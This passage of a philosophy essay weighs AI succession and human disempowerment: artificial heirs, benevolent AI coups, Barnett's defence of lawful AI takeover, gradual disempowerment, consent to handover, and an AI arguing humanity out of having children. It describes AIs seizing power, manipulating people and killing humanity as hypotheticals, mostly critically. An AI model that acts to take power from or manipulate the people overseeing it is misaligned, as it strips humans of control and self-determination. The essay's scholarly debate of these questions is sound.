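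The speed of the decline also matters. In a one-child world, the first people to have small families would have some twenty generations after them, so a cure for cancer would still be worth finding. Only the last few, very small generations would live in something like James's world. If everyone stopped having children at once, the whole population would live in that world.

Shiller replies briefly that the last humans need not feel despair or loneliness, because they would have the company of one another and of "their artificial progeny". John Danaher goes further in *Why we should create artificial offspring* (2018), arguing that our successors don't have to be human to sustain the meaning of our lives. He thinks it matters that later beings live lives roughly like ours, with similar values and projects, but not that they belong to our biological species. Personal or family ties can't be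 what matters either, because people in the infertility story despair over the end of the whole human race, most of whom are strangers to them. Artificial beings could live lives like ours, and they might keep our projects going for longer because they would be less prone to disease and accident.

Danaher allows that people might have both human and artificial offspring, and he doesn't conclude that humans should stop having children. His argument is about making present lives more meaningful, not future ones happier. He also responds to the philosopher Mark Johnston's worry that Scheffler's view turns life into a Ponzi scheme, in which each generation depends on the next to give its life meaning. Danaher doubts that the troubles of some distant generation would undo the meaning of our lives, but he thinks there should at least be a reasonable prospect that the chain of generations will continue,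 a prospect that sturdier heirs would improve.

Living among artificial people might still be lonely. Scheffler says that we find comfort in leaving behind people who know us, so that the future seems "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. Balistreri points out that an artificial child might be self-sufficient from the start and much cleverer than its parents, who might not understand its choices. He suggests that they would bond more easily if the child grew up slowly, as human children do.

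Danaher's answer works only for successors who share our values and projects. Shiller's successors have to be happy, diverse and efficient, but they may not care about poetry or about curing diseases they can't catch. The more designers depart from human nature to improve the successors' lives, the less the last humans may recognise those successors as heirs.

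## Losing power by force, by lawful transfer and by consent

Humanity could survive for as long as its AI successors do and still have no say in anything important. Nobody would have to die early, and people could have as many children as they liked, so they would have no complaint of murder or forced sterilisation. They could still complain of losing power, and how serious that complaint is may depend on whether the AIs seized the power, bought it or were given it.

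### What a benevolent coup takes away

The bloodless coup leaves people healthier and richer under AI rule. If only the quality of people's experiences counts, they lost nothing after the first frightening weekend, and on the total view the world with the coup is better than the world without it. Anyone who thinks they did lose something has to identify a loss other than worse experiences.

One candidate is autonomy. According to Noema's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, the word first referred to a Greek city-state's ability to make its own laws, and in the last three centuries it has come to mean the capacity to live by one's own reasons and motivations. People under the AIs could still choose their friends, hobbies and religion, and so keep most of their personal autonomy, but they would lose the older, political kind.

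A sceptic could ask how much political autonomy people had to lose. One vote in an electorate of a hundred million almost never decides anything, and billions of people live under governments they can't vote out. For people in a dictatorship, the coup replaces one ruler they can't remove with another, better one. Citizens of a democracy lose more, because they share the power to dismiss their government. Each person's share is tiny, but voters use that power often.

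The power to dismiss a ruler is partly insurance against bad government. If an AI government had a one in a thousand chance each year of turning cruel or incompetent, the chance of this happening at least once would be about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. People who could remove the government would suffer only briefly each time, but without that power they would suffer for as long as the bad government lasted. If we stipulate that the AIs will always govern well, people don't need this insurance, so that part of the loss disappears.

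Suppose parents secretly take over their forty-year-old daughter's savings and invest the money better than she would have, without ever stealing from her. Most people would still think she has a grievance, since the decisions were hers to make. By the same reasoning, a benevolent AI coup wrongs everyone alive at the time, including those who come to prefer the AIs' government.

The coup's effect on people born afterwards is less clear. Nobody takes power from a girl born fifty years later, because she never had any. But she lives under rulers she can't remove, and on one view Bales discusses, that is enough for them to dominate her, however kind they are. The same would be true if her grandparents had voted the AIs into permanent power. Her life would be the same either way, so the vote could be better for her only if her grandparents had some right to decide on her behalf.

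### Barnett's defence of a peaceful transfer

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, distinguishes violent disempowerment, in which AIs take power by force, from peaceful disempowerment, in which humans willingly transfer it through legal and economic processes. He thinks the violent kind is morally bad and the peaceful kind is probably good, or at worst neutral. He says the term "AI takeover" makes people think of a revolution, but it also covers AIs that gain legal rights and "get hired to run our society fair and square".

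In 2023 he had described how he thought AI was most likely to lead to disaster. People would hand more and more work to AIs, until the share of output produced by AIs and robots rose from 10% to nearly 100% within one to ten years. Humans would retire and remain in charge only in name, with AIs holding the actual power. At first almost all the AIs would be content to work for humans, but their values would drift, and at some point they might decide to stop listening. He called this outcome very bad, even though it required no deception and the AIs began almost perfectly aligned with what humans wanted.

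When a critic later quoted the passage as evidence that he had changed his mind, Barnett replied that it was still his best guess about how things could go wrong. He said he had worded it badly and should have distinguished the two kinds of disempowerment. But the 2023 story doesn't fit neatly into either kind, because everything in it is peaceful and lawful until the AIs stop listening to humans, who by then have no means left to resist.

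Barnett compares humanity to the eighteenth-century aristocracy, which lost much of its relative power through the industrial revolution. Few people now think this was bad. Many individual aristocrats profited from industry, and most other people ended up better off too. He argues that AIs' interests may also count, and that humans and AIs could trade to mutual benefit even if their goals differed.

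His best-known case concerns robots that are functionally identical to humans and feel happiness and pain exactly as we do, but are made of silicon and look like machines. They come to own the vast majority of the world's wealth by lawful means. Barnett would find it strange to worry about this, because the robots have essentially the same moral worth as humans and the same right to make their own choices. Since we let humans grow rich and powerful by lawful means, we should let the robots do so too. Anyone who worries about a peaceful AI takeover therefore has to point to a morally relevant difference between it and the robots' success.

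Barnett considers two possible differences and rejects both. The first is that the robots would never kill humans, because they are just like us. He answers that humans have committed genocide against other humans over arbitrary characteristics, so the robots might too, although it is very unlikely. The second is that the robots would be sure to share our values. He replies that humans don't all share values either, and points to the differences between China and the United States.

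If the successors are valuable, the robot case shows that being made of silicon is no reason to keep someone poor or powerless. But it doesn't show that the result is harmless, because it assumes we don't object when humans do the same thing, and many people do. If 1% of humans lawfully bought nearly everything, the other 99% would have good reason to worry about their wages, newspapers and elections, and most countries have taxes and competition laws partly to prevent this. Someone who thinks such concentrated wealth is dangerous can object to the robots on the same grounds, without prejudice against machines.

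The case also leaves out some of the most important differences between humans and AIs. Robots that function exactly like humans presumably want homes, farms and parks, as rich humans do, but AIs that run on electricity might have no use for farms. A human minority takes generations to become a majority, whereas a software company could copy an AI ten billion times in an afternoon. If each copy had a vote, the AIs could lawfully win every election from then on.

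### What lawful owners could do

A critic asked Barnett about the farmland case, in which lawful purchases leave people without food. Barnett agreed that it would be bad if a large fraction of humanity became destitute and died, and said it would be just as bad if humans had caused it. But he thinks this is unlikely, because automation would create so much wealth that meeting everyone's material needs would be easy. People could live on charity, welfare payments, help from relatives, or interest and dividends, or by selling their assets. Some could still do jobs where customers prefer a human, such as childcare.

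With this answer, Barnett gives up the idea that any lawful transfer is acceptable. The buyers in the farmland case break no law, and he still condemns the outcome. His defence therefore rests on a forecast about how well humans will live, which his critics dispute. One of them thinks that jobs reserved for humans would employ only a tiny fraction of the people who need work, and that we shouldn't make more than 90% of humanity depend on welfare or charity to survive, because people lose their bargaining power when others don't depend on their work.

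Barnett compares future humans to comfortable pensioners, who no longer work but own assets. Critics reply that AIs would probably be better investors and so would eventually own nearly everything. This could happen even as humans get steadily richer, for example if AIs start with 1% of all wealth and earn 10% a year on it, while humans earn 5% on theirs and nobody spends any capital.

| Years from the start | Human wealth compared with the start | Human share of all wealth |
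|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 50 | 11 times as much | 91% |
| 100 | 130 times as much | 49% |
| 150 | 1,500 times as much | 8% |
| 200 | 17,000 times as much | 0.9% |

After two centuries, the humans are extremely rich in cheap factory goods. But the amount of land on Earth is fixed, and if its price rises in line with total wealth, the amount humans can afford falls with their share of that wealth. They could have bought 99% of the land at the start and could buy less than 1% at the end. Barnett's abundance and the farmland famine can therefore both happen, at least for people who don't already own land. Whether the famine happens depends on whether growing food still requires land that others will pay more for.

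Barnett expects the law to protect humans' property. He points out that every individual is extremely weak compared with the rest of society, yet few people fear that it will kill and rob them, because legal institutions prevent it. A critic asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat. Barnett's comparison holds up better if AIs need the law to protect them from one another, because they might then be reluctant to weaken it by robbing anyone. But a legal system can protect some of its subjects and exclude others, as slave-owning societies did, often enforcing contracts reliably among free people.

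Another critic is alarmed by what could follow a peaceful takeover. Once in charge, the AIs might conclude that humans use too many resources. They could then reduce humans' rights and cull them until a small population lived in something like a nature reserve. Under the definitions used here, that route would be killing, even though the means were legitimate. Barnett doesn't claim that this is impossible. He says that we should do our best to shape the future well, but that we don't deny rights to human groups just because they might someday misuse power.

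The same critic accepts that AIs might be entitled to own property but still thinks their makers have a special responsibility. He imagines a large nursery of babies who, according to an oracle, will have enormous influence on the world. It would be right to take more than the usual care over their upbringing. We should likewise care which kinds of AI we create and not treat all of them as equally good heirs. The case shows that "they won fairly" is an incomplete defence for an AI company that chose the winners' characters and built them to win. It can't justify keeping the babies out of power when they grow up, and the critic doesn't use it for that.

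The lawful route also requires lawmakers to give AIs rights, which 72% of Americans opposed in the Blue Rose poll that Teslo reported. Legislatures often pass unpopular laws, so one might do it anyway, and the transfer would then be legal even though most people had not agreed to it.

### How institutions could stop depending on people

Unlike most stories about AI taking power, which have a villain, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose their influence even if no AI sets out to seize it and every AI does roughly what its owner asks.

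The argument starts from the fact that economies, cultures and states now serve people tolerably well. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. It is also because these systems need people to do the work and the thinking, so a country or company that neglects people too badly stops functioning. We hardly notice this because no society has ever been without it. AI could remove this dependence one area at a time.

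In the economy, companies replace workers with AIs that are cheaper or better, and companies that refuse lose business to competitors that do. Wages shrink as a share of income. Because workers are also customers, production then shifts away from what ordinary people want to buy. If wages fall from 60% of all spending to 5%, a business can ignore wage earners almost entirely and do well by selling computer chips and power stations to other automated businesses.

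Culture depends on people to write the songs, tell the jokes, keep one another company and pass on ideas, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it would tend to run out of believers. Once AIs write most of what people read and are many people's closest companions, ideas can spread because they hold attention or suit whoever runs the AIs, and harming the people who believe them does less to stop their spread.

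States need taxpayers, clerks, police officers and soldiers. A ruler who alienates them all can't raise money or enforce orders, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. A state that taxes AI companies, staffs its offices with AI and uses drones to fight can manage without its citizens' cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such a state would have little incentive to represent its citizens, and it could use the same AI to influence what they think.

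The pressure to replace people spreads between areas of society, which makes it harder for people to use their strength in one area to protect themselves in another, for example by voting for laws that save jobs. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising. The resulting laws and attitudes let them replace more people and grow richer. Politicians and managers who resist lose out to competitors who go along with the change.

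Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks although they may be living better than ever, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure what they need. The investors in the table above lose only relative power as long as land and food stay affordable. The decline could end in extinction because it would be global and permanent, and because keeping humans alive and thriving takes a substantial part of the Earth's resources.

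The proposed remedies include taxing AI revenue and sharing it out, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. Making each AI obey its owner would not be enough, because the owners themselves are under pressure.

This argument about incentives is weakest where it moves quickly from people not being needed to their interests being ignored. Children and pensioners produce little, yet most rich countries spend heavily on both. Norway has received enormous oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. Institutions can evidently outlast the conditions that produced them, at least for a while. But the workers who support children and pensioners love them or expect to be pensioners themselves, and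 Norwegians still staff their own army and tax office. Nobody has seen how a state treats its citizens when it could do without almost all of them.

The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of several such scenarios, points out that they assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted while humans gradually lose power. A society could respond to mass unemployment by halting that progress. In the Blue Rose poll, 58% of respondents said they would press a button to stop AI from advancing. But a country that stopped alone might fear falling behind the others, the kind of pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe.

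Some people who build AI describe the same pressure. Mowshowitz quotes the pseudonymous OpenAI employee roon as saying that organisations end up hastening the arrival of powerful AI and giving more of themselves to it, whatever their original goals. Teslo told a reporter that some people she has met in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own.

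### Whether a result that nobody chose can be voluntary

Every step of a gradual disempowerment could be voluntary. Nobody forces a company to use AI managers, a lonely man to prefer an AI friend or a minister to automate a department. But they could all make these choices without anyone choosing the loss of human power that results.

Suppose that 100 companies each consider replacing their human managers with AIs. Each replacement earns the company 10 units of profit but weakens human influence everywhere, which leaves the people at every company, including its own, 0.2 units worse off. Whatever the others do, each company comes out 9.8 units ahead by replacing its managers. If all 100 do it, each gains 10 and loses 20, so their free and well-informed decisions leave everyone 10 units worse off than if nobody had done it, an outcome none of them would have chosen.

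Drivers stuck in a traffic jam are in a similar position. Each chose to drive, and perhaps accepted the risk of a jam, but it would be odd to say they consented to it. If that were consent, nearly every bad outcome markets have produced would count as voluntary.

Barnett could fairly reply that nobody voted for the industrial revolution either, and that requiring collective consent for every large social change would have ruled out most of history, including many parts we're glad about. But the people who lived through the industrial revolution could respond to it. Workers formed unions and went on strike, and parliaments passed factory laws and extended the vote. Ordinary people had this influence largely because employers and governments needed them. A change that nobody chose is easier to accept if people can still correct it, and gradual disempowerment takes away their means of doing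 so.

### What valid consent would require

A deliberate handover could avoid this problem, because somebody would actually put the question. Whether a "yes" would then make the transfer legitimate depends on how people came to give it. Five conditions seem necessary for valid consent to succession:

- **Information.** People understand what they are giving up and what they will get, including how uncertain the benefits are.
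- **Real alternatives.** People who refuse can still expect an acceptable life.
- **Absence of manipulation.** People reach the decision by their own reasoning, and nobody has worked on their beliefs or wishes in ways that get around it.
- **A way back.** People can reverse the decision if they come to regret it.
- **Authority.** Those who decide have the right to do so for people who disagree and for people who don't exist yet.

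Ordinary medical consent meets most of these conditions. A patient who agrees to an operation should know the risks and be free to refuse, and the surgeon shouldn't have lied about the diagnosis. Consent to a handover of power is harder because the handover would affect eight billion people at once.

Current proposals for a handover give people too little information to consent to it. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a passage that Teslo quotes, would rather let a godlike AI choose the direction of humanity, provided that we have determined "to our own satisfaction" that it is fully aligned. Teslo doubts that we could ever determine this, and she struggled to get a concrete account of life after a handover. People also may not be able to authorise decisions they don't understand. They can authorise an expert to decide for them, as patients do, but they normally rely on other experts to notice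 if the first one goes wrong, and no human could do that for a superintelligence.

People disagree about whether there are real alternatives to AI rule. One builder of AI told Teslo that being ruled by an AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence arrived, and that it was still much better than everyone dying. If somebody else had created that danger, his acceptance would be sensible, like a passenger's decision to jump from a burning ship, but it would not be an endorsement of whoever set the fire. When the people offering protection also created the danger, agreement to their offer counts for very little. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, believes that humans should keep control and could do so by monitoring AIs and keeping trustworthy ones ahead of dangerous ones. According to Mowshowitz, Barak also expects this to fail on the current path.

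Individuals can consent to some things they can't undo, including surgery and sterilisation. But John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should be void, because someone who makes it gives up the freedom that is the reason for respecting their choices. A permanent handover is more like Mill's contract than like surgery. A supporter of handover could object that this comparison assumes its conclusion, since a benevolent AI would not treat people as slaves. But slavery is wrong partly because only the master's kindness protects the slave, and after a permanent handover people would depend on the AI's benevolence in the same way.

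Whether a handover can be reversed also affects whether some people have the authority to decide it for others. If six billion adults voted and 70% chose the handover, 1.8 billion would have refused it. Democracies bind minorities all the time, and this is fair partly because the losers can try again at the next election. If there is no next election, a simple majority seems too little. Perhaps the dissenters could keep some territory under human rule, but they would be relying on the AIs to respect its border.

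Nobody can ask people who haven't been born yet whether they consent to a handover. If Sagan's 500 trillion future people are all still to come, each person now alive would be deciding for about 62,000 of them. Refusing a handover also decides something for them, since they might have been safer or happier under the AIs. But later generations could still choose to hand over power after a refusal, whereas they couldn't take it back after a permanent handover. Few people think parents may sign away a child's right to vote as an adult, even though parents make other irreversible choices for their children, such as which country they grow up in.

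Teslo objects to handover mainly on grounds of self-determination. In the optimistic version, people would be "comfortably maintained" in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided, and she finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there. She told a reporter that AI reverses the founding myth of Silicon Valley, because for the first time the stated goal of a technology is to reduce human agency. Unlike critics who expect a handover to end in slaughter, she thinks that people would lose much of what they love about being human even if it succeeded.

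The people most likely to arrange a handover to AI seem to favour it more than the public does. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community support a handover and that support is higher still inside the AI companies. The estimate is one observer's impression, not a survey result. In the Blue Rose poll, 68% of Americans wanted humans to make all major decisions and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control.

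These polls cover about 4% of the world's population and ask about a future that nobody has experienced, so opinions could change a lot. They are still evidence against going ahead now on the assumption that people will be grateful. Even if a majority were in favour, it would still matter whether people had understood the choice and could change their minds.

### An AI that argues everyone out of having children

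In one of Torres's examples, a superintelligence persuades everyone, by argument alone, to stop having children. On the equivalence view, this is harmless as long as the last humans live contentedly. The case also easily meets several conditions of consent. Anyone who disagreed could have had children, and no dissenters are overruled because everyone came to agree. Nor does anyone have to consent on behalf of descendants, since there are none, although on the further-loss view their absence is the main thing wrong with the outcome.

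For a while, people could reverse the decision to stop having children. If all births stopped at once, few people could have children naturally after about 45 years, when the youngest women would be in their mid-forties. Frozen embryos and artificial wombs might extend that period, but probably only with the help of the AI that had argued against using them.

The doubtful conditions for consent are that people are informed and not manipulated. Honest arguments aren't manipulation, and if Benatar's books had persuaded everyone, we would probably say that humanity had made a strange but free decision. A superintelligence, unlike Benatar, would argue far better than anyone who might answer it. Suppose there are fifty good reasons to have children and fifty good reasons not to, and the AI clearly explains only the reasons not to. People would be badly misled even though everything the AI told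 them was true.

A useful test is whether the AI could have persuaded people of the opposite. If it could have, we can learn from their agreement what the AI wanted, but very little about whether having children is wrong. Agreement won by human persuaders can pass this test because people can usually find someone equally able on the other side. Agreement won by AI might also pass if several superintelligences with different aims argued the question in public, although it would be hard to know that they hadn't made a deal.

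The persuader's interests matter too. If AIs stand to inherit the Earth, a superintelligence that persuades people to stop having children is like a doctor who advises a patient to refuse treatment and is also the main heir in the patient's will. The advice may be right, but the patient should get a second opinion. Persuading everyone would also be suspicious. Some communities have wanted large families in almost all circumstances, so to end childbearing in all of them, the superintelligence would need either an extraordinarily good argument or some means other than argument.

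If the AI did trick people into not having children, the result would be much like that of the sterilising virus, except that the victims would lose the wish to have children rather than the ability. They might never feel deprived, which makes the harm harder to see, but the AI would still have made one of the largest decisions of their lives without their knowledge.

### Growing content after the choice has closed

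Suppose people choose AI care in a fair and well-informed vote, with the right to end the arrangement at any time during the first thirty years. They never use the right, it lapses, and a century later everyone is content. Their contentment may seem to ratify the choice.

John Locke described a man who is carried, asleep, into a locked room with someone he longs to talk to. He wakes up and gladly stays. Locke thought that the man stayed voluntarily, although he wasn't free to leave. People in AI care would be in the same position. They would be living as they wish, which is better than living there in misery, but if their wishes changed, they would find that they couldn't leave.

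Contentment is also weaker evidence when people can't leave. People who stay when they could leave give us some evidence of how they compare their life with the alternatives, but people who can't leave may have adjusted their wishes to what is available, as people in confinement often do. In AI care the carers also choose the entertainment, the schooling and perhaps the companions, so they do much to produce the contentment that is supposed to justify them. Someone born into that care might not know what else they could want.

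The vote met most of the conditions for validity. Its main defect is that people born later never had the choice, which keeping the right to leave would fix. A legal right might not be enough, however. A century after the handover, nobody who had run a hospital or power station before it would be alive. If no humans had learned to do it since, people would have to decline even if the AIs offered to hand everything back. To keep the right usable, some people would have to go on learning and doing difficult jobs that machines did better, for generations, as a precaution. Many would find this pointless, and the case for stopping would look stronger every year.

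The loss of skill may also be bad in itself. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, objects to a future in which "loving, paternalistic intelligences" do everything essential while humans enjoy the benefits. In one of the essay's examples, a friend who had never tried to set a speed record in *Pokémon Blue* set a new world record after spending a couple of days giving instructions to an AI. The friend gained very little of what usually makes a record worth having. Teslo also worries about how people would remain useful to one another once machines did all the work, and has found no satisfying answer.

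People cared for by AIs might answer that humans still play chess, although computers have beaten them for decades, and that most of what makes life good has never depended on being the best or the most useful. That is a fair reply about games and friendship, but it is less convincing about government, medicine and farming, where doing the work themselves also keeps people from being at someone else's mercy. Someone who has weighed that and prefers to be cared for is making an understandable choice, but a child born into care a hundred years later hasn't made that choice and never will unless someone has kept the alternatives working.

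## Whether a world's history is part of its value

Killing, forced sterilisation and coups deprive people of years of life, children, or a say in how they are governed. A scorer can add up these losses without mentioning that anyone did wrong. To find out whether the wrongdoing makes the world worse beyond these losses, one must compare two worlds in which people lose exactly the same things but a crime occurs in only one.

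### The asteroid test

In one hypothetical world, the asteroid world, an asteroid hits the Earth one night in 2050 and everyone dies within the hour. AI systems that had no part in it survive in orbit, then come down and inherit the planet. In a second, the murdered world, AIs nudged the same asteroid onto its course years earlier, and no human ever found out. The same number of people die in both worlds, with the same pain and fear. By 2400 the same happy AIs live in each, with no record of how their world began.

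The thought experiment has the killers use an asteroid because other weapons would spoil the comparison. People who watched their own machines turn on them might feel betrayed, which victims of an asteroid would not, and the murdered world would then be worse because its people suffered more.

In an in-between version, the AIs see a natural asteroid coming, could easily deflect it, and choose to watch. Philosophers have long disputed whether letting this happen is as bad as aiming the asteroid. Thomson, in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem*, describes the kind of paired cases they use to settle the question. Alfred wants his wife dead and puts cleaning fluid in her coffee, while Bert, who hates his wife just as much, only lets her die. Some philosophers see no moral difference between the two men and conclude that killing is no worse than letting die. But Hill, in *Error Theories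 and Bare-Difference Methodology*, points out that other matched pairs give the opposite impression, so at least one of the reactions must be mistaken. Our gut reaction to the asteroid cases could be mistaken too, so it isn't enough to settle the question.

People tend to judge harm more harshly when humans cause it than when nature does. In four experiments reported in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014), participants did so even when the harm was the same, such as the number of birds killed by an oil spill. Their feelings at the time accounted for the whole difference. Siegrist and Sütterlin treat the difference as a bias, but this assumes that an outcome can't be worse because somebody caused it.

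Some of the reaction may have nothing to do with wrongdoing. *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line* matched natural and artificial harms for outcome and severity, and found a preference for the natural ones. An artificial harm, such as injury by a falling power line, need not involve a crime. Part of what people dislike about the murdered world could therefore be that machines caused the deaths, which they would dislike just as much if the AIs had knocked the asteroid off course by accident.

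### Equal worlds and unequal acts

The simplest answer to the test is that the two worlds are equally good, even though the AIs in the murdered world did something monstrous. The victims lost the same years in both worlds, and everyone alive in 2400 has the same life. Anyone who calls the murdered world worse has to accept that a world can be worse without being worse for anybody. Many people already accept this when they say that a world with fewer happy people is worse, but that world contains less happiness, and the murdered world lacks nothing of that kind.

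On this view, a constraint against murder already deals with the crime, and marking the world down as well would charge for it twice.

Suppose two boats are sinking, equally far from shore, with ten people in each. A storm damaged one, and a murderer drilled holes in the other and fled. The coastguard can reach only one. Most people would tell the crew to toss a coin or, if one boat had an extra passenger, to go to that one. If death by murder made the world worse than death by accident, the crew would have a reason to go to the murderer's victims first, and perhaps to save nine of them instead of ten people from the other boat. The example isn't conclusive, because the murderer has already acted by the time the coastguard hears about it, and rescuing his victims would turn a murder into an attempted murder, which is nearly as wicked.

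Other cases suggest the opposite. If archaeologists found the bones of a hundred villagers in a five-thousand-year-old mass grave, it would seem reasonable to hope, before the test results came back, that the villagers had died in a flood and not a massacre. They are dead either way, and nobody alive has a stake in the answer. But the hope would make no sense if the two histories were equally good.

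The wickedness of a massacre seems to add fairly little to how bad a world's history is. Few people would prefer a flood that killed 110 villagers to a raid that killed 100. Anyone who doesn't prefer the flood is treating the wickedness of the raid as at most a tenth as bad as the 100 deaths.

### Outcomes that include what people did

Amartya Sen (2009), in *The Idea of Justice*, gives the main argument for scoring the murdered world lower. He distinguishes a culmination outcome, which is the final result apart from how it came about, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes the actions, agents, relationships and processes involved. The two worlds of the asteroid test have the same culmination outcome, an Earth that belongs to happy AIs, but their comprehensive outcomes differ because only one includes a murder. Sen sees no reason to leave such things out when judging a state of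 affairs.

His everyday examples are much smaller. A guest may be delighted when a host offers the most comfortable chair at a long party, but would not run to grab it before the others. Kim wants to spend Sunday at home. He might do so freely, or thugs might order him to stay indoors and threaten to punish him if he leaves. He spends the day at home either way, but it is plainly worse when he is under guard.

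These examples persuade partly because they include someone who can mind what happens. Kim loses the chance to change his plans and go for a walk. In the murdered world, the victims lose only what the asteroid would have taken anyway, and nobody ever learns of the crime. Extending the judgment about Kim to that world requires a further premise, that a process can make things worse even when it leaves nobody worse off. Sen's distinction allows for that premise but doesn't prove it.

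Sen takes an example from the Bhagavad Gita, the Hindu scripture in which the warrior Arjuna faces an army that includes his own relatives and loses the will to fight, and Krishna tells him to do his duty. Sen largely takes Arjuna's side. He thinks Arjuna was right to care both about how many people would die and about the fact that he would be killing them himself. He also thinks Arjuna's doubts raise the question of whether extensive killing can build a just world.

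*Sen and the Bhagavad Gita* (2012) disputes this reading. Arjuna had fought relatives before, and the worry he expressed was about the sin that would fall on him, which makes him a poor example of concern for the victims. If he had left the field, the battle would have gone ahead without him and the unjust side would probably have won. An AI that refused to join a massacre might be in the same position. If other AIs killed everyone anyway, its refusal would change the comprehensive outcome, which includes who did what, but would hardly change how good the world was.

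Sen doesn't expect everyone to rank comprehensive outcomes alike. After Othello murders Desdemona, he can't see the event as the visiting nobleman Lodovico does, and Sen thinks it would be ridiculous to insist that he should. Similarly, an AI that had steered the asteroid would have reason to rank the murdered world far below the other one, while an AI that had played no part might see only a small difference, so we couldn't represent both judgments by giving the murdered world a single number.

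Including the process that produced a world in its value doesn't settle how much that process counts. *Sen and the Bhagavad Gita* interprets Sen as holding that one probably shouldn't sacrifice an innocent person to make others better off on average, but that one has to weigh the gain against the person's autonomy. On this view, a large enough gain might justify the sacrifice.

### A stolen Earth

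Robert Nozick gave history a much larger role in his theory of who is entitled to what. Nozick (1974), in *Distributive Justice*, an extract from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, separates end-state principles, under which justice depends only on who has what, from historical principles, under which it also depends on how they came to have it. He defends a historical principle, that people are entitled to what they hold if they fairly acquired it when nobody owned it, or fairly received it from someone who was entitled to it. A thief isn't entitled to keep stolen goods just because his victims could have given them to him. Similarly, we can't judge whether people are justly imprisoned without knowing what they did.

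By this test, the asteroid world and the murdered world still differ in 2400. After a natural asteroid kills everyone, nobody owns the Earth, and the surviving AIs can acquire it as people acquire anything unowned. The AIs of the murdered world hold the same land unjustly. So do AIs created centuries later, even though they killed nobody. Essential Scholars (2023), in an introduction to Nozick, gives the example of Smith, who steals Brown's car and gives it to Jones. Jones isn't entitled to the car, even without knowing about the theft.

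Jones can at least return it, but the AIs can't return the Earth, because its owners and everyone who might have inherited from them are dead. Nozick lists questions that arise when the descendants of wrongdoers and victims live with the results of an old injustice, such as how far back we must go to put it right, and admits that he knows of no thorough answer. But it would be odd if killers owed nothing because they had left no survivors, when they would have owed the planet to even a few.

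An unjust world isn't necessarily a worse one, since a delightful planet could have been stolen. We can conclude from Nozick's theory that the murdered world is worse only if we add that justice is one of the things that make a world good, and he doesn't argue for that in the extract.

The total view does not take account of history merely by counting the years that the victims lost. Nozick observes that nothing essential changes if an end-state principle looks at a sequence of moments instead of a single one. A total over all of time still leaves out who did what to whom, so it gives the asteroid world and the murdered world the same score.

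### Building the wrong into the outcome

Knutsson's replacement case is awkward for consequentialists, who believe that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Using Sen's idea, they can reply that the outcome of killing everyone includes the killing, which is terrible, so that outcome is not the best one.

Philosophers call this move consequentializing. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, describes taking whatever a rival to consequentialism treats as relevant to right and wrong and treating it as relevant to the ranking of outcomes instead. He argues that this works for any plausible rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* applies the method to a theory that tells people to keep the Ten Commandments, by ranking the outcomes in which the agent keeps them above those in which the agent doesn't.

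In *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011), an opponent keeps producing cases in which the act with the best consequences would be wrong, such as convicting an innocent man to prevent a riot, and the consequentialist keeps revising the account of what makes consequences good. This can look like a trick, because if some revision could answer every case, the claim that an act is right when it has the best consequences would be a tautology.

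Brown shows that not every moral theory can be restated as the view that right acts are those with the best outcomes. For example, some theories allow for situations in which a person can't avoid acting wrongly. On the best-outcomes view, at least one of any finite set of options must be right, because at least one has an outcome that no other beats.

Constraints are also hard to build into the value of outcomes. Suppose an AI can stop a rival from murdering eight billion people only by murdering one billion itself. If murders make outcomes worse, the AI should kill the billion, because that means seven billion fewer murders. A constraint against murder forbids this. To get the same answer from a ranking of outcomes, we would need one ranking for the AI and another for onlookers, as Sen allows. Brown replies that this gives up the idea of a single good that everyone ought to maximise. It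 also means that nobody could tell from the world's score whether the AI had acted rightly.

Circularity is the more serious worry when comparing worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* notes that if killing is worse than letting die by definition, the question of whether it is worse has a trivial answer. Similarly, someone might rate a world where AIs murder us lower because murder is wrong, then cite that low rating as the reason AIs shouldn't murder us. The philosophers E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross raised an early version of this objection, holding that if a broken promise is a bad thing, that is only because breaking promises is wrong, so its badness can't be what makes it wrong.

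The ranking avoids circularity if it has some independent support. According to the encyclopedia's entry on consequentializing, some philosophers take a ranking of outcomes to show what someone ought to prefer, and they point out that this can differ from what anyone ought to do. If my child is in the smaller of two groups of drowning people, I ought to hope that the rescuer saves that group, even if the rescuer ought to save the larger one.

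The mass grave gives this kind of independent support, because people who hope that the villagers died in a flood have no decision to make and no verdict to defend. If an uninvolved onlooker has reason to hope that the last humans died by accident, the lower score for the murdered world is more than a device for getting the right verdict. But the hope can justify only a penalty in proportion to its strength, and it seemed weak. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* says the more important question is whether we should consequentialize a theory, assuming that we can. If the aim is to explain why AIs mustn't kill everyone, a constraint does that directly, without requiring a guess about the size of the penalty.

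### Countries that began in conquest

Many people live in places that their ancestors took by force. The Normans conquered England in 1066, and a few years later they devastated much of the north, where a great many people starved. Those deaths are not counted in England's life expectancy today. If two countries offer their citizens the same health, wages, freedoms and friendships, life is equally good in both, even if one began with an invasion and the other with a treaty.

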